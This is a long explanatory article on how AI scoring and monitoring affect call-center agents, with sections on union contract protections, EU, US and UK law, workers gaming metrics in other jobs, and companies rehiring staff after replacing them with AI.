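Home working gives employers another way to put pressure on agents. *Spatial Control, Precarity, and Union Resistance in Digital Remote Work* (Doellgast, O'Brady and Kim, 2026) uses interviews, focus groups and a worker survey to study the move to home working in US and Canadian call centers. It defines "spatial control" as the power employers gain because agents want to work from home and employers can often decide whether to let them.

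They link this control to less secure jobs, incomes and representation. O'Brady told Isaacs that employers have limited refunds for equipment and made workers bear the cost of power cuts and internet failures. Workers also file fewer grievances because they worry about losing the right to work from home, and they no longer see colleagues and union representatives in person. Local unions have resisted with uneven success.

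In a union survey of 2,891 call-center members, however, home workers reported slightly less monitoring than those in centers, except for voice recording (CWA 2024). The union conducted the survey with researchers from Cornell and McMaster in December 2022 and January 2023, and 60 percent of respondents worked from home. Among home workers, 73 percent said voice recording happened often or constantly, compared with 69 percent in centers. Home workers also worked more overtime and had less time away from calls, but they were less exhausted and less likely to want to leave. This may be partly because many of them had chosen to work from home.

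O'Brady says that home workers often aren't willing to strike, but in the survey they were at least as willing to protest as other agents. People may say they would protest and then decide not to risk it. Home workers were most likely to say they would protest over the right to work from home (81 percent). An employer that threatened to take this right away from everyone might therefore provoke a fight, but threatening one agent could keep her quiet, for example about an inaccurate score.

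### When software learns from the best agents

Experienced agents have some bargaining power because they know things beginners don't, such as how to calm an angry customer or which refund rule applies. Once the company has transcripts of all their calls, it can train software on their methods and use it to suggest those methods to everyone. The AI assistant that Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied appeared to do this.

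*Backfiring AI?* (Yuan, Aseri and Ramasubbu, 2026) uses a game-theoretic model to examine what happens when the same workers also compete for pay. The workers differ in "hard" skills, which the software can pass on, and "soft" skills, which it can't. *Unintended consequences* (Schmitt, 2026) reports Yuan's example of a firm that pays software engineers by results. An AI tool that has learned from the best programmers helps weaker ones catch up. Some of the weaker programmers were already better at communication or critical thinking, so they now overtake the best programmers, who become discouraged and produce less.

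Aseri points out in Maryland Smith's *AI Adoption Can Backfire* (2026) that if the top performers who train the AI do worse work, its advice also gets worse, which hurts the colleagues who rely on it.

For example, this could happen in a call center where Ana and Ben compete for a bonus. Ana knows the products well, and Ben is better with people. Each worker's score is the sum of their product knowledge and people skills, and the higher scorer gets the bonus.

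| Invented example | Ana | Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 9 + 4 = 13 | 5 + 6 = 11 | 24 |
| Strong AI, same effort | 9 + 4 = 13 | 9 + 6 = 15 | 28 |
| Strong AI, after Ana gives up and it learns from her weaker work | 5 + 4 = 9 | 5 + 6 = 11 | 20 |
| Weak AI | 9 + 4 = 13 | 6 + 6 = 12 | 25 |

With the strong AI, the firm does better at first, but Ana can no longer win and stops trying. The weak AI helps Ben without letting him overtake her, so she still has a reason to work hard. Yuan and her colleagues recommend limiting how powerful the AI is. Guaranteeing top performers' pay may not help, because workers with guaranteed pay have less reason to compete.

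This applies less to call centers where commissions and bonuses are a small part of agents' pay. If the center gives a bonus to everyone who reaches a fixed target, Ben's improvement doesn't reduce Ana's pay unless managers respond by raising the target. The top-ranked sales workers who became less productive after AI feedback may have lost efficiency rather than motivation, so their decline doesn't clearly support the model.

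Aseri advises top performers to demand exclusive use, at least for a time, of any AI trained on their skills. Few call-center agents could insist on this. The employer already has recordings of their past calls, so they can withhold only what they might learn in the future.

### Managers or the technology?

The workers Dencik and colleagues interviewed had many complaints about monitoring. One at BT said agents used to start with 10 or 11 targets and now had 14 to 16. But they mostly blamed managers, company culture and the pursuit of profit. Eleni, who worked for Teleperformance in Greece, said the pressure came from her supervisor and was "not from a computer". Others said much depended on whether a manager was lenient or followed every number closely.

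One case shows why they might see it that way. Grace, at BT, remembered an older colleague who liked to listen to the whole problem before he started working on it. This made him slow, and the company eventually pushed him out. The software had measured his time correctly, but managers decided that slow calls were bad.

However, call center workers deal with their supervisors every day and rarely meet a software developer or a director. They may also have stopped noticing the technology. One worker in Greece said nobody could imagine the job without constant measurement. The interviews took place before language models could cheaply review every call, and the researchers found many of the BT workers through their union. The interviews are good evidence of how workers explain their problems, but weaker evidence of the causes.

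Partnership on AI found that some employers used AI assessments of calls only for coaching, while others used them in performance evaluations. Managers' choices, rather than the technology, explain differences like this. But one person needs software to find 384 mistakes in a year of calls, and buying it for one manager gives the same capability to her less scrupulous colleagues.

Automated scoring could in principle protect agents from unfair supervisors. Suppose two agents each handle 90 percent of their calls properly. A supervisor who scores five calls from each can pick five good ones for her friend, who gets 100 percent, and five bad ones for the other agent, who gets zero. If software scores all their calls and treats both agents alike, they get about the same score. The supervisor can no longer skew the average by choosing which calls count, but she can still pick an agent's worst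 calls for a disciplinary file.

Automated scoring protects agents from favoritism only if their average scores affect decisions about them. None of the studies discussed here measured favoritism before and after a center automated its scoring, and software can be consistently unfair to an agent with a certain accent. Supervisors also keep some discretion over how to respond to a score. If a supervisor's friend and another agent both drop to 80 percent, she can send the friend for coaching and give the other agent a warning.

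## What can union contracts and law change?

Unions can bargain over how supervisors use call scores, and lawmakers can restrict it. Some American phone companies have had such rules for years, but negotiators wrote them for supervisors who listened to a few calls a month. Software that scores every call makes some of these rules nearly useless and others more important.

### Notice and limits on discipline

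The *2018 Agreement* (2018) between the Communications Workers of America (CWA) and AT&T had separate rules for two kinds of monitoring. If a supervisor wanted to sample a particular agent's calls, the company had to tell her that day. She could choose whether the supervisor listened remotely or sat beside her, and even a remote listener had to be in her work area. She got feedback by the end of her next shift. The company could discipline her over these calls only for gross customer abuse, fraud or privacy violations, or if coaching had failed.

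The company could also listen to calls without notice to check how a process was working. It could discuss the results with the agent to help her improve, but it couldn't use them to appraise or discipline her.

If software scores every call, a company can satisfy a notice rule by telling agents every morning that it will monitor them, which does little to help them. Limits on discipline protect agents better, but it's unclear which of AT&T's two sets of rules would apply. The first covered sampling aimed at a specific employee, and software that scores everyone isn't aimed at anyone in particular. Under the second, the company couldn't use the scores in appraisals at all.

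AT&T also had to notify the union and warn employees before introducing new technology for recording or sampling calls. If a manager broke this rule, a neutral outsider could suspend the system for that manager's team for 30 days. After another violation at the same center, the suspension would cover the whole center and last 60 days. Losing the system probably deters managers more than having to withdraw a warning given to one agent.

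According to CWA's *AT&T "Legacy T" Bargaining Report #28*, the company proposed in one round of bargaining to monitor some calls secretly and to allow discipline based on both secret and open monitoring. Union negotiators replied that before the contract had monitoring rules, a manager could continually monitor one person to find an excuse to fire them. The report gives only the union's account.

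Portside's *'Constantly Monitored'*, a reposted news article, reports that at some call centers the union has won a contract guarantee that managers will record calls only for training, and not to evaluate or discipline anyone.

### Caps and bans

CWA's *2024 Regional Labor Agreement* (2024) limits managers at AT&T Mobility, AT&T's wireless business, to observing eight calls per agent per month. The manager and the agent take turns picking the calls, starting with the manager. The agent's picks must last at least three minutes. Managers can select extra calls for coaching, but can't use them for discipline except in cases of misconduct.

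To see how much this could change, suppose two agents each take 1,600 calls a month, one handling 90 percent of them properly and the other 80 percent. Managers pick their four calls at random, while the agents always pick good ones.

| Invented example | 90 percent agent | 80 percent agent |
|---|---|---|
| Bad calls a manager could use in a year, if software scores every call | 1,920 | 3,840 |
| Bad calls a manager could use in a year, under the cap | about 5 | about 10 |
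| Average score, if software scores every call | 90 | 80 |
| Average score under the cap | 95 | 90 |

The cap makes it much harder to build a case against an agent from her mistakes. But it halves the gap between the two agents' average scores, and with only eight calls a month, chance could easily hide the remaining difference. The agreement's letter on call observation does not make clear whether software that scores a call is "observing" it. Unions that want to keep the protection would have to settle this in the next contract.

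A ban on keyword searches deals more directly with the problem of selective evidence. O'Brady told Isaacs that one union agreement, which he didn't name, forbids managers to use such searches to track calls. A manager could still read transcripts one by one, but would need far more time to find the same mistakes. The ban would also have to cover requests to a language model, since a manager can ask one to find every rude call without typing a keyword.

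The broadest ban is in CWA's *Evoque CBA May 2022* (2022), a contract covering technicians at a company that runs data centers. It includes the company's 2019 promise not to electronically monitor employees or use electronic monitoring as a basis for discipline. A call center could accept the ban on discipline based on monitoring, but it could hardly accept a ban on monitoring itself, because it needs to know which agents are free before it can route a call.

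### Team scores in Germany and Italy

O'Brady and his colleagues studied cases in Germany and Italy where managers could monitor only teams, not individuals. At Deutsche Telekom, Germany's largest telecommunications company, employee representatives got the company to agree to collect performance data only for groups of at least five people, Portside reports. It also agreed not to let algorithms fire anyone without human involvement, and not to use digital monitoring data to discipline or dismiss individuals.

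These representatives sit on a works council, which employees elect and which is legally separate from the union. Germany's Works Constitution Act gives the council a right of co-determination over technology that can monitor employees' behavior or performance, so an employer needs the council's agreement before using it. If talks fail, a conciliation board with a neutral chair makes a binding decision. The law doesn't require team-level data, but it gives the council enough leverage to ask for it. Most large German companies have a council, but most small ones don't.

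Italy's Workers' Statute of 1970 works in a similar way. It lets employers install equipment that could monitor workers remotely, but only for certain purposes, such as safety or organizing production. Employers also need an agreement with worker representatives or, if they can't get one, permission from the labor inspectorate. A 2015 reform exempted the tools that employees use to do their work, so employers and unions can argue over whether a given piece of call-center software is such a tool.

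Managers can still work out an individual's average from team averages. Suppose six agents take equal numbers of calls, and their average handle time is 6.5 minutes. One of them goes on vacation, and the team average falls to 6 minutes. Her manager can calculate that her own average is about 9 minutes (6 × 6.5 − 5 × 6), although both team averages meet the five-person minimum. To prevent this, an agreement would also have to limit how often managers get the figures or how they can regroup people.

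Team data also makes it harder to coach individuals. Trainers at the European company used AI analysis of each agent's calls for this. A center with only team data would need the older method of having someone sit with the agent and listen.

### Challenging a score

A right to challenge a score is useful only if the agent can see the score and review the call, and if someone has the time and authority to correct the score. British workers felt less negative about AI scoring where scores were easy to challenge. In unionized American centers, an agent can usually file a grievance, a formal complaint that may end in arbitration, but this is a slow way to correct the score for one call.

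A worker may also be afraid to use her right to contest a score if managers can take away her permission to work from home. O'Brady told Isaacs that some unions have negotiated rules that stop managers from arbitrarily refusing requests to work from home. Such rules could indirectly make it safer to contest a score.

Other clauses require a person to check the software's conclusions before anyone acts on them. AFSCME, a large American public-sector union, publishes training slides titled *Electronic Monitoring and Surveillance in the Workplace* (2026), which suggest making that check independent and forbidding discipline based on the software alone. These rules would help an agent whose accent the software misheard. An agent whose manager had searched her transcripts and found real mistakes would get little help from them and would need a limit on searches instead.

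### A say before the purchase

Pannini and Benassi found that British employers often consulted worker representatives only after deciding to adopt AI, when there was little left to influence. By then the company may have signed a contract with a vendor and tied bonuses to the scores. AFSCME therefore also suggests a clause requiring the employer to notify the union and bargain before introducing, expanding or modifying electronic monitoring. Covering modifications is important because a vendor can change everyone's scores with a software update.

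After complaints about the tool that the Canada Revenue Agency used to assess its contact-center agents, the union PSAC got the agency to sign an agreement in June 2023 to replace it. According to PSAC, the agency promised to do so within 18 months and to start consulting the union on the replacement within 60 days. The tool may not have used AI, but a similar clause could cover tools that do.

A permanent committee can deal with changes that come up between contracts. The Union of Taxation Employees' *CRA/UTE Contact Centre Committee Terms of Reference* sets up a joint committee on working conditions in the same agency's contact center. According to CWA's *It's in Your Contract*, a contract at Frontier Communications in California includes a structure for addressing the introduction of AI tools. Such committees give workers information and a chance to be heard, but management may still be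 free to ignore what they say.

The same article describes a case in which a union enforced this kind of promise. Management at the news organization POLITICO introduced AI tools without following the safeguards in its union contract, and the union won in arbitration. The workers were journalists, but an arbitrator could apply the same reasoning to a call center that skipped a step its contract required.

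### How many union members have these protections?

Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026) reports a survey of 1,634 American union members in many industries. In January and February 2025, the polling company YouGov asked them whether their contract required the employer to do any of six things, such as notifying workers before introducing automated tracking.

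Thirty-eight percent reported at least one such provision. The most common was notice, at 23 percent. Eighteen percent said the employer had to explain how it would use the data, and 12 percent said they had a right to correct the data. Most of those with any provision reported only one or two.

However, 42 percent didn't know what their contract contained, and only about 20 percent said they had none of these protections. The report still describes a majority of members as lacking them. If the members who gave an answer were right, the share with a provision could be anywhere from 38 to 80 percent. A protection that members have never heard of is of limited use, though, because they won't notice when a manager violates it.

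Newer contracts did not have more provisions overall:

| Year of the last contract | Members reporting at least one provision |
|---|---|
| 2021 or earlier | 51 percent |
| 2022 | 23 percent |
| 2023 | 31 percent |
| 2024 or 2025 | 36 percent |

The share rose after 2022, perhaps because unions were starting to respond to AI, but that doesn't explain why the oldest contracts did best. Members may also be wrong about their contracts.

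Members whose unions had prepared to strike, or had invited them to bargaining sessions, were about 7 percentage points more likely to report a provision. Members with provisions were also more likely to say they had meaningful input into technology at work. But Equitable Growth notes that neither link proves causation. Unions that involve their members probably win more and tell members more about what they won.

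In the survey, union members who had a right to dispute decisions understood the tools better but didn't feel they had more influence over them, perhaps because a worker who wins a dispute changes only her own case. The results weren't broken out for call-center workers, and the survey covered only union members, while most American workers don't have a union.

### Where unions get their leverage

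*Contested Automation* (2026), an article in *Work and Occupations*, analyzes how unions contest the harm that algorithms and AI do to job quality in call centers. It combines labor process theory, which is about how employers try to control work and how workers resist, with the power resources approach, which is about what gives workers leverage, such as legal rights or the ability to strike.

The agreements described above drew on different kinds of leverage. Deutsche Telekom's works council could rely on the law, while American unions depend more on the threat of disruption. CWA's *The Union Difference in Telecom Builds on Past Fights Over Workplace Technology* recounts that more than 25 years ago, workers at Bell Atlantic, now Verizon, went on strike for 18 days and eventually won more time off the phones and protections against electronic surveillance. Few unions can easily do the same,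 particularly when their members work alone at home.

Employers also have leverage, since they can often move the work. In a comparative working paper, Doellgast and others conclude that negotiations over AI are more effective where employers can't easily escape them, where workers have support for a collective voice, and where unions include all kinds of workers. Outsourced agents may need protection most, but their employer could lose its client if it agreed to monitor them less.

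### The law in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act has banned employers from using AI to infer employees' emotions from their voices or faces since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. Software may still detect that an agent has raised her voice, as long as it doesn't infer that she is angry. The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, so it doesn't apply to a sentiment score based on a transcript alone. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines also let call centers use voice software to track customers' emotions, so a manager might still hold a caller's bad mood against the agent.

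The act also classes AI that evaluates workers' performance as high-risk. Employers will have to assign competent people to oversee such systems and tell workers about them in advance. These rules were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. Human oversight will become compulsory in December 2027, according to Pannini and Benassi, so European agents can't yet rely on it.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation already gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions that a computer makes alone. Having a manager sign off on whatever the software recommends may not get a company around this rule, because in 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A court could treat a call-center agent's quality score the same way if the score almost entirely determined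 the agent's bonus.

In 2022, Hungary's data protection authority fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints (roughly €650,000) for using AI to analyze emotions in recorded customer service calls. The bank had used the results partly to decide which customers to call back. France's data protection authority considers that employers generally may not record all of their employees' calls, which would rule out using recordings to score every call.

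Britain has no law specifically on AI. Pannini and Benassi describe its approach as based on principles that each sector's regulators apply. Britain kept a version of the EU's data protection rules after Brexit, but a 2025 act made it easier for companies to make fully automated decisions. People affected by a significant automated decision can still contest it and ask for a human to intervene.

American law mostly leaves the matter to employers and unions. Since 2022, New York has required private employers to give new employees written notice of electronic monitoring, but the law doesn't limit what employers do with the results. In 2025, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or fire people. The state's privacy agency has adopted narrower rules, which give businesses until January 1, 2027 to start notifying workers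 when software replaces human judgment in important decisions about them. The rules may not cover employers whose managers really make the final decision.

Even these state rules may not last. Bloomberg Law's *Labor Pushes AI Protections in Work Contracts* (2026) reported in April that federal oversight was lax and that the White House had urged Congress to overturn state AI regulations. In Canada, a telecommunications union alliance has called for government restrictions on AI-based monitoring, according to Narcity's *Telecom union wants restrictions over use of AI*.

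### What employers object to

Employers argue that restrictions would make service worse. The US Chamber of Commerce, as quoted by Portside, says AI gives insight into workers' performance and allows targeted coaching. The experiments on AI feedback support this for new agents. But a limit on discipline doesn't prevent coaching, and AT&T Mobility's managers can select extra calls for coaching. Caps and team-only data are harder to defend against this argument because they can keep a manager from noticing an agent who needs help.

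Companies may also object that they need flexibility. In the 2024 agreement, AT&T Mobility wrote that it could not commit to limiting changes in sales commissions because its business was too competitive and dynamic. A company could say the same about scoring rules, since products and customers' problems change every month. Bargaining over every new checklist question before using it would be slow. An agreement could let managers change the checklist freely for coaching and require bargaining only when a change affects pay or discipline.

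Restrictions also cost employers money, because human reviewers need time to hear appeals and managers may take longer to dismiss someone who can't do the job. O'Brady argues in reply that harsh monitoring hurts employers too, because stress leads to absences and resignations, and frightened workers don't tell managers when new technology is failing. He says managers in the German and Italian cases often agreed with team-only monitoring because it encouraged professionalism. The experiment at the Chinese carmaker, where extra inspections cost more than they gained, supports his point about turnover, but no trial has compared call centers with and without these agreements.

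An employer that still finds the rules too expensive can send its calls elsewhere. AT&T Mobility's general policy is not to contract out traditional wireless work if this would directly cause layoffs, but the company wrote that it couldn't make specific commitments. Outsourced centers tend to monitor agents most, so a contract that protects agents in one center could lead the employer to move some calls to agents whom managers watch more closely.

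## Do these findings hold outside call centers?

Employers already use similar software on workers outside call centers, such as cashiers, delivery drivers and Co-op's legal staff. To predict how it will affect them, we need to know why a finding held in call centers and whether the same reason applies in the new job.

### What made call centers easy to measure

Call-center work comes in short, separate tasks, and the phone system records nearly all of them. When an agent takes 1,600 calls a month, most of the luck in her results evens out. Agents in the same queue also get roughly the same mix of calls, so their averages are fairly easy to compare.

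In *The Call Centre and the Future of Work*, Woodcock and Carrigan discuss whether this kind of monitoring could spread. Woodcock thought it suited call centers because their output is clear and easy to count, whereas teaching and care work are much harder to reduce to comparable metrics. Their interview took place before language models could cheaply grade a conversation or a page of notes. Software can now score almost any recorded speech, text or screen activity, but it can't increase the number of tasks a worker does or make two workers' tasks alike.

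Suppose a software developer finishes ten tasks a month, and software judges each one perfectly. If 90 percent of her work is good in the long run, her monthly score will typically be off by nearly 10 percentage points (√(0.9 × 0.1 / 10)), compared with under 1 point for the agent with 1,600 calls. More accurate software can't reduce this error, because it comes from the small number of tasks. Her manager could score every line of code instead, but a program can be bad even if each line looks fine.

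Scores can also mislead when some workers have harder tasks than others. Suppose two equally good nurses each give 95 percent of doses on time to stable patients and 75 percent to unstable ones. If unstable patients receive a fifth of one nurse's doses and three-fifths of the other's, the first nurse scores 91 percent and the second 83. A ward that gives its sickest patients to its best nurses could rank those nurses last.

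The call-center findings therefore carry over under different conditions:

| Finding in call centers | What another job needs for it to apply |
|---|---|
| Occasional checks deter fraud | A clear rule, and workers who know that someone checks |
| Detailed feedback helps beginners | Frequent, similar tasks and agreement on what good work is |
| Scoring everything makes averages more precise | Hundreds of comparable tasks per worker |
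| Targets draw effort away from unmeasured work | Something valuable that the measure misses |
| Punitive use goes with more exhaustion | Managers who can use the data against workers |

Jobs that are hard to measure nearly always include work that goes unmeasured, and they often don't meet the conditions for useful feedback and precise averages. If AI scoring spreads to these jobs, it is more likely to bring the problems seen in call centers than the benefits.

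### Cashiers, developers and nurses

| | Cashier | Software developer | Nurse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical task | One sale, a minute or two | One change to a program, hours to weeks | One patient's care over a shift |
| Existing record | Scans, payments, video | Code, comments, messages | Chart entries, medication scans |
| What AI could add | A score for what the cashier says | A judgment of each change | A judgment of each note |
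| What the record misses | Help given away from the till | Advice to colleagues, problems avoided | Noticing that a patient looks worse |
| Comparing workers | Fairly easy within a shift | Hard, since tasks differ and people share them | Hard without adjusting for patients |
| When mistakes show | Usually the same day | Sometimes months later | Sometimes days later, on another nurse's shift |

Cashiers are the closest match to call-center workers. In 2026 Burger King announced the rollout of Patty, an AI chatbot in workers' headsets that tracks whether cashiers say please and thank you, according to Knowable Magazine's *Your boss is watching you* (2026). This tracking is much like the rule that led to Hannah losing her job, and cashiers could game it just as easily by saying "thank you" to everyone in a flat voice. A restaurant is also noisier than a phone line, and colleagues stand close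 together, so the software may more often miss words or attribute them to the wrong person.

A software developer's work leaves a detailed record but is not necessarily easy to score. If her manager counts completed changes, she can split one change into five. If software judges the quality of her code and an AI assistant wrote half of it, the score partly measures the assistant. The call-center evidence on gaming applies well to software development, but the evidence on handle time hardly applies.

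Nursing is very different from call-center work overall, but some of its tasks are similar. Hand-washing, for example, is short, frequent and governed by a clear rule. Staats, Dai and colleagues (2017) studied electronic monitoring of hand-washing in *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring*. The research covered more than 5,200 caregivers at 42 hospitals over more than three years, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *What studying hand-washing is teaching about compliance*.

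Staats and colleagues found that caregivers' compliance with hand-washing rose at first under monitoring and then gradually declined. When several units stopped monitoring individuals, compliance fell below where it had been before monitoring began. Caregivers may have come to see hand-washing as something they did for the monitor. Managers in those units may also have already lost interest in hygiene, which would explain part of the fall. Most call-center trials were too short to detect such a pattern.

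### How far has this spread?

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, direct, evaluate or discipline workers. In *Algorithmic management in the workplace*, Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu (2025) surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries for the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. In the United States, 90 percent said their firms had at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79 percent in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40 percent in Japan.

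The survey listed 15 tools and counted any firm that used at least one of them, even if it was just software that draws up shift schedules or records working hours. The tools didn't have to use AI or even analyze the data they collected. The OECD acknowledges that this broad definition explains the high totals.

Fewer firms used tools that resemble call scoring. In the four European countries, 67 percent of firms used software to monitor workers, but only 35 percent used it to evaluate them, for instance by setting targets or keeping a leaderboard. In Japan, the figures were 32 and 11 percent. European firms were less likely to monitor the content of calls and emails than to track hours or speed. Across all six countries, 14 percent of firms used software to sanction poor performance, and 23 percent used it to reward good performance.

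More than three-quarters of US managers said their firms had at least ten of the 15 tools. This share is so high that some managers may simply have agreed with most of the list, but it could also be high because American law restricts employers less.

Sixty percent of the managers who used the tools thought the tools improved their decisions, though they may not be well placed to judge this. Nearly two-thirds also had at least one concern, most often that it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision.

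Workers report less monitoring than managers do. *Estimating the prevalence of automated management and surveillance technologies at work* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2024) draws on a July 2024 survey of 1,273 American workers. About 68 percent reported some electronic monitoring, including cameras, but only 37 percent said their employer electronically tracked their productivity. The worker and manager surveys don't necessarily conflict, because a firm can own a tool and use it on only some of its staff, and workers may not know they are being monitored.

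Shaping Tomorrow's *The Manager in the Machine* (2026) describes a survey, published in February 2026 by the EU agency Eurofound, of almost 4,000 people who find work through online platforms. About 78 percent had their time tracked, 67 percent had their communications monitored, and 53 percent had their screens or keystrokes monitored. The most skilled tasks were managed most intensively, so skill doesn't seem to protect workers from monitoring. But platform workers do everything online, often for clients they never meet, so monitoring is probably less common in ordinary jobs.

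### Do monitored workers elsewhere report the same harm?

Hertel-Fernandez also compared workers by how often their employers tracked their productivity:

| | Never tracked | Tracked all the time |
|---|---|---|
| Work faster than is healthy or safe | 15 percent | 46 percent |
| Feel anxious at work at least some of the time | 41 percent | 53 percent |
| Had a work injury in the past year | about 4 percent | about 9 percent |

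Some of these gaps could arise because warehouses are more dangerous and more heavily monitored than offices. But the injury gap remained, at 5.2 versus 9.6 percent, after he adjusted for industry, occupation, employer size and workers' own characteristics. This gap is still uncertain because only about 7 percent of the sample, or roughly 90 people, had been injured.

The purpose of monitoring mattered a great deal, as it did in the surveys of call-center agents. Among workers who strongly agreed that their employer used monitoring for discipline, 57 percent said they had to work too fast, compared with 14 percent of those who strongly disagreed. Hertel-Fernandez found no link between working too fast and monitoring that workers thought was meant to protect them or help them improve.

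Like the call-center surveys, however, this survey questioned each worker only once, so something else, such as a harsh boss, could explain both the answers about monitoring and the answers about strain. Because these surveys could all be wrong for the same reason, their agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears.

### What workers do when monitoring closes one door

Field studies that follow behavior over time avoid much of this problem. Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2013), in *Cleaning House*, studied 392 American restaurants whose owners installed software to detect theft by waiters. The software sent managers a weekly list of blatant cases, such as waiters who canceled a sale after pocketing the customer's cash. The installation team's schedule determined which restaurants got it first, so the researchers could compare them with restaurants still waiting.

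Detected theft fell by 22 percent, or $24 a week per restaurant. Revenue rose by $2,975 a week, about 7 percent. Some of the increase could be cash that waiters had previously stolen without triggering an alert. But tips also rose, from 14.8 percent of the bill to about 15.1, which suggests better service. Most of the change came from waiters who stayed, although those with a record of theft were more likely to leave.

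The waiters earned much of their income from tips, which helps explain the result. Those who could no longer steal could make up the lost income by selling more drinks and looking after customers. A call-center agent on a flat wage who stops faking her break codes has no such reason to work harder, so a similar revenue gain is probably most likely in jobs with commissions or tips.

Truck drivers had a more dangerous way to make up for lost income. In December 2017, the US government began requiring nearly all semi-trucks to have electronic devices that log driving hours, to stop tired drivers from exceeding the legal limits. Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller analyzed four million roadside inspections, comparing small carriers that had to install the devices with eight large ones that had installed them years earlier.

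Under the federal mandate for monitoring devices in trucks, carriers with a single truck had 43 percent fewer violations of the limits on hours but 26 percent more violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding, according to the University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*. Drivers who earn more by covering more miles had a reason to drive faster when they couldn't work extra hours. The government had predicted that such a rule would prevent 1,844 crashes a year, but small carriers' crashes didn't fall and may have risen.

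Enforcement mattered as well as the device. The most serious violations of the limits fell by about 36 percent soon after the rule began, and by more than half once the government enforced it strictly, the researchers write in MHL News' *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*

By contrast, an earlier government study, reported in the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking, found that trucks with electronic logs had an 11.7 percent lower crash rate than trucks without them. But the study covered only 11 carriers, mostly large ones, and they may have put the devices in trucks that were already safer. Preventable crashes were only 5.1 percent lower, a smaller difference than one would expect if the devices worked by keeping drivers alert. The later study is stronger because it follows carriers before and after a rule they didn't choose. Still, large fleets can also discipline drivers for speeding,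 so the devices may well work better at those fleets.

The trucking result fits the multitask model of Holmstrom and Milgrom, in which workers shift effort toward the tasks that pay. But many single-truck drivers work for themselves, so the result is better evidence about monitoring by a government than by an employer.

Amazon's warehouses resemble call centers in how they monitor workers. Handheld scanners record the time between one item and the next, and managers expect workers to meet an hourly rate. Cheon and Erickson (2025), in *Fulfillment of the Work Games*, interviewed 16 workers as part of a two-year ethnography and found tricks that a call-center agent would recognize. Some workers logged out for five minutes when the system gave them a slow route, hoping for a better one. One printed the barcodes and scanned them instead of walking to each shelf. Another would get a friend at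 the next station to scan an item during his break so the system wouldn't register him as idle.

Not every trick hurt the company. A worker with ten copies of a book could scan one copy ten times and then shelve them all together. This may be faster, but if he miscounts, the inventory is wrong.

Managers kept considerable power even in a workplace full of scanners. When the system recorded someone as idle because a conveyor had stopped, the worker had to persuade a manager to correct it. Workers said it helped to be on good terms with the manager, and one said managers sometimes hid hours in the system to improve their own figures. The system also couldn't track jobs such as restocking stations, so someone had to enter that time by hand. Sixteen interviews can't show how common any of this is, and workers may not have told the interviewers about their most effective tricks.

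### Judging everything at almost no cost

The older call-center record is a poor guide to what happens when review costs almost nothing. In the audit experiment, checking a pledge cost as much as the original call. Almog and colleagues paid three graduate students $6,480 in all to grade their participants' captions, while ChatGPT graded them all for $11.67, plus a day of programming. Each student graded every caption, so a human grade cost about 52 cents. An AI grade cost less than a third of a cent, not counting the programming.

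AI grading is cheap enough that a hospital could grade every nursing note even if it expected to learn very little. But people still have to check whether the grades are right. A call center can ask an experienced agent to listen to a few hundred calls, but checking grades for nursing notes or computer code takes an expert, which makes it tempting to use the scores without checking them.

AI also evaluates what workers say and write on a scale that people never could. In skilled jobs, this includes choices that workers consider their own, such as how a lawyer explains a will or how a nurse describes a patient's pain. Call-center agents who already followed a script had less of this freedom to lose, so their reactions may not predict those of professionals.

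Praise from software may also motivate people less than praise from a person. Almog and colleagues asked participants how happy a high score from their assigned judge would make them, apart from the money. The average was 4.41 out of 5 for a human judge and 4.09 for ChatGPT. The difference was small and came from a short online task, but it could matter more in jobs where people work hard partly because a respected colleague will see the result.

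### When the recordings train a replacement

For decades, companies recorded agents mainly to coach or discipline them and to settle disputes. They can now also use the recordings to train software that does the agents' work. A good call may therefore raise an agent's score and also help the company replace her later.

No field study discussed here has measured how workers respond to that prospect. The closest evidence is the debt-collection trial, in which new employees who believed AI had written their feedback worried more about being replaced and collected less money. Experienced workers might keep their best methods from being recorded, if they can.

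Replacing agents with AI would also weaken a firm's financial reason to treat them well. By the earlier estimate, an outsourced center loses about $5,700 each time it has to replace an agent with a new hire. If an AI service bot is going to take over an agent's calls anyway, the center avoids that loss when she quits. In the wage model, a worker who expects to lose her job soon has less to fear from being caught shirking, so a firm may have to pay her more or watch her more closely.

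It is hard to tell how many agents bots have already replaced. A center with 30 percent annual turnover could cut its staff by up to about a quarter in a year just by not hiring, and none of those jobs would appear in a count of layoffs. Companies also have a reason to exaggerate how much AI has let them cut, since investors may reward them for it.

Some firms have turned back to human workers after relying on AI. Bussewitz (2026) reports in *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants* that the Swedish payments company Klarna began recruiting human customer service staff again in 2025. Klarna's chief executive acknowledged that the company had gone too far in relying on a chatbot to cut costs. Ford said in June 2026 that it had hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers after AI tools for quality control fell short.

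Bussewitz notes that it is hard to know how common such reversals are, partly because companies don't always announce them. In some studies, roughly a third of companies that tried to replace workers with AI had rehired some of them or regretted the decision, according to TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026). That figure isn't specific to call centers, and it includes companies that regretted their cuts but never reversed them. The other two-thirds or so had done neither, although some may not have had time to find out how well the software worked.

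Much of the commentary on rehiring also comes from staffing firms and companies that sell hiring tests, which benefit when employers recruit. Rehired workers may not get their old jobs back, since bots may keep the simple requests and leave them the harder calls. Brooks Holtom, a management professor whom Bussewitz interviewed, suggests that a returning retail worker could audit a chatbot's conversations with customers, much as a quality reviewer checks a call-center agent's calls.
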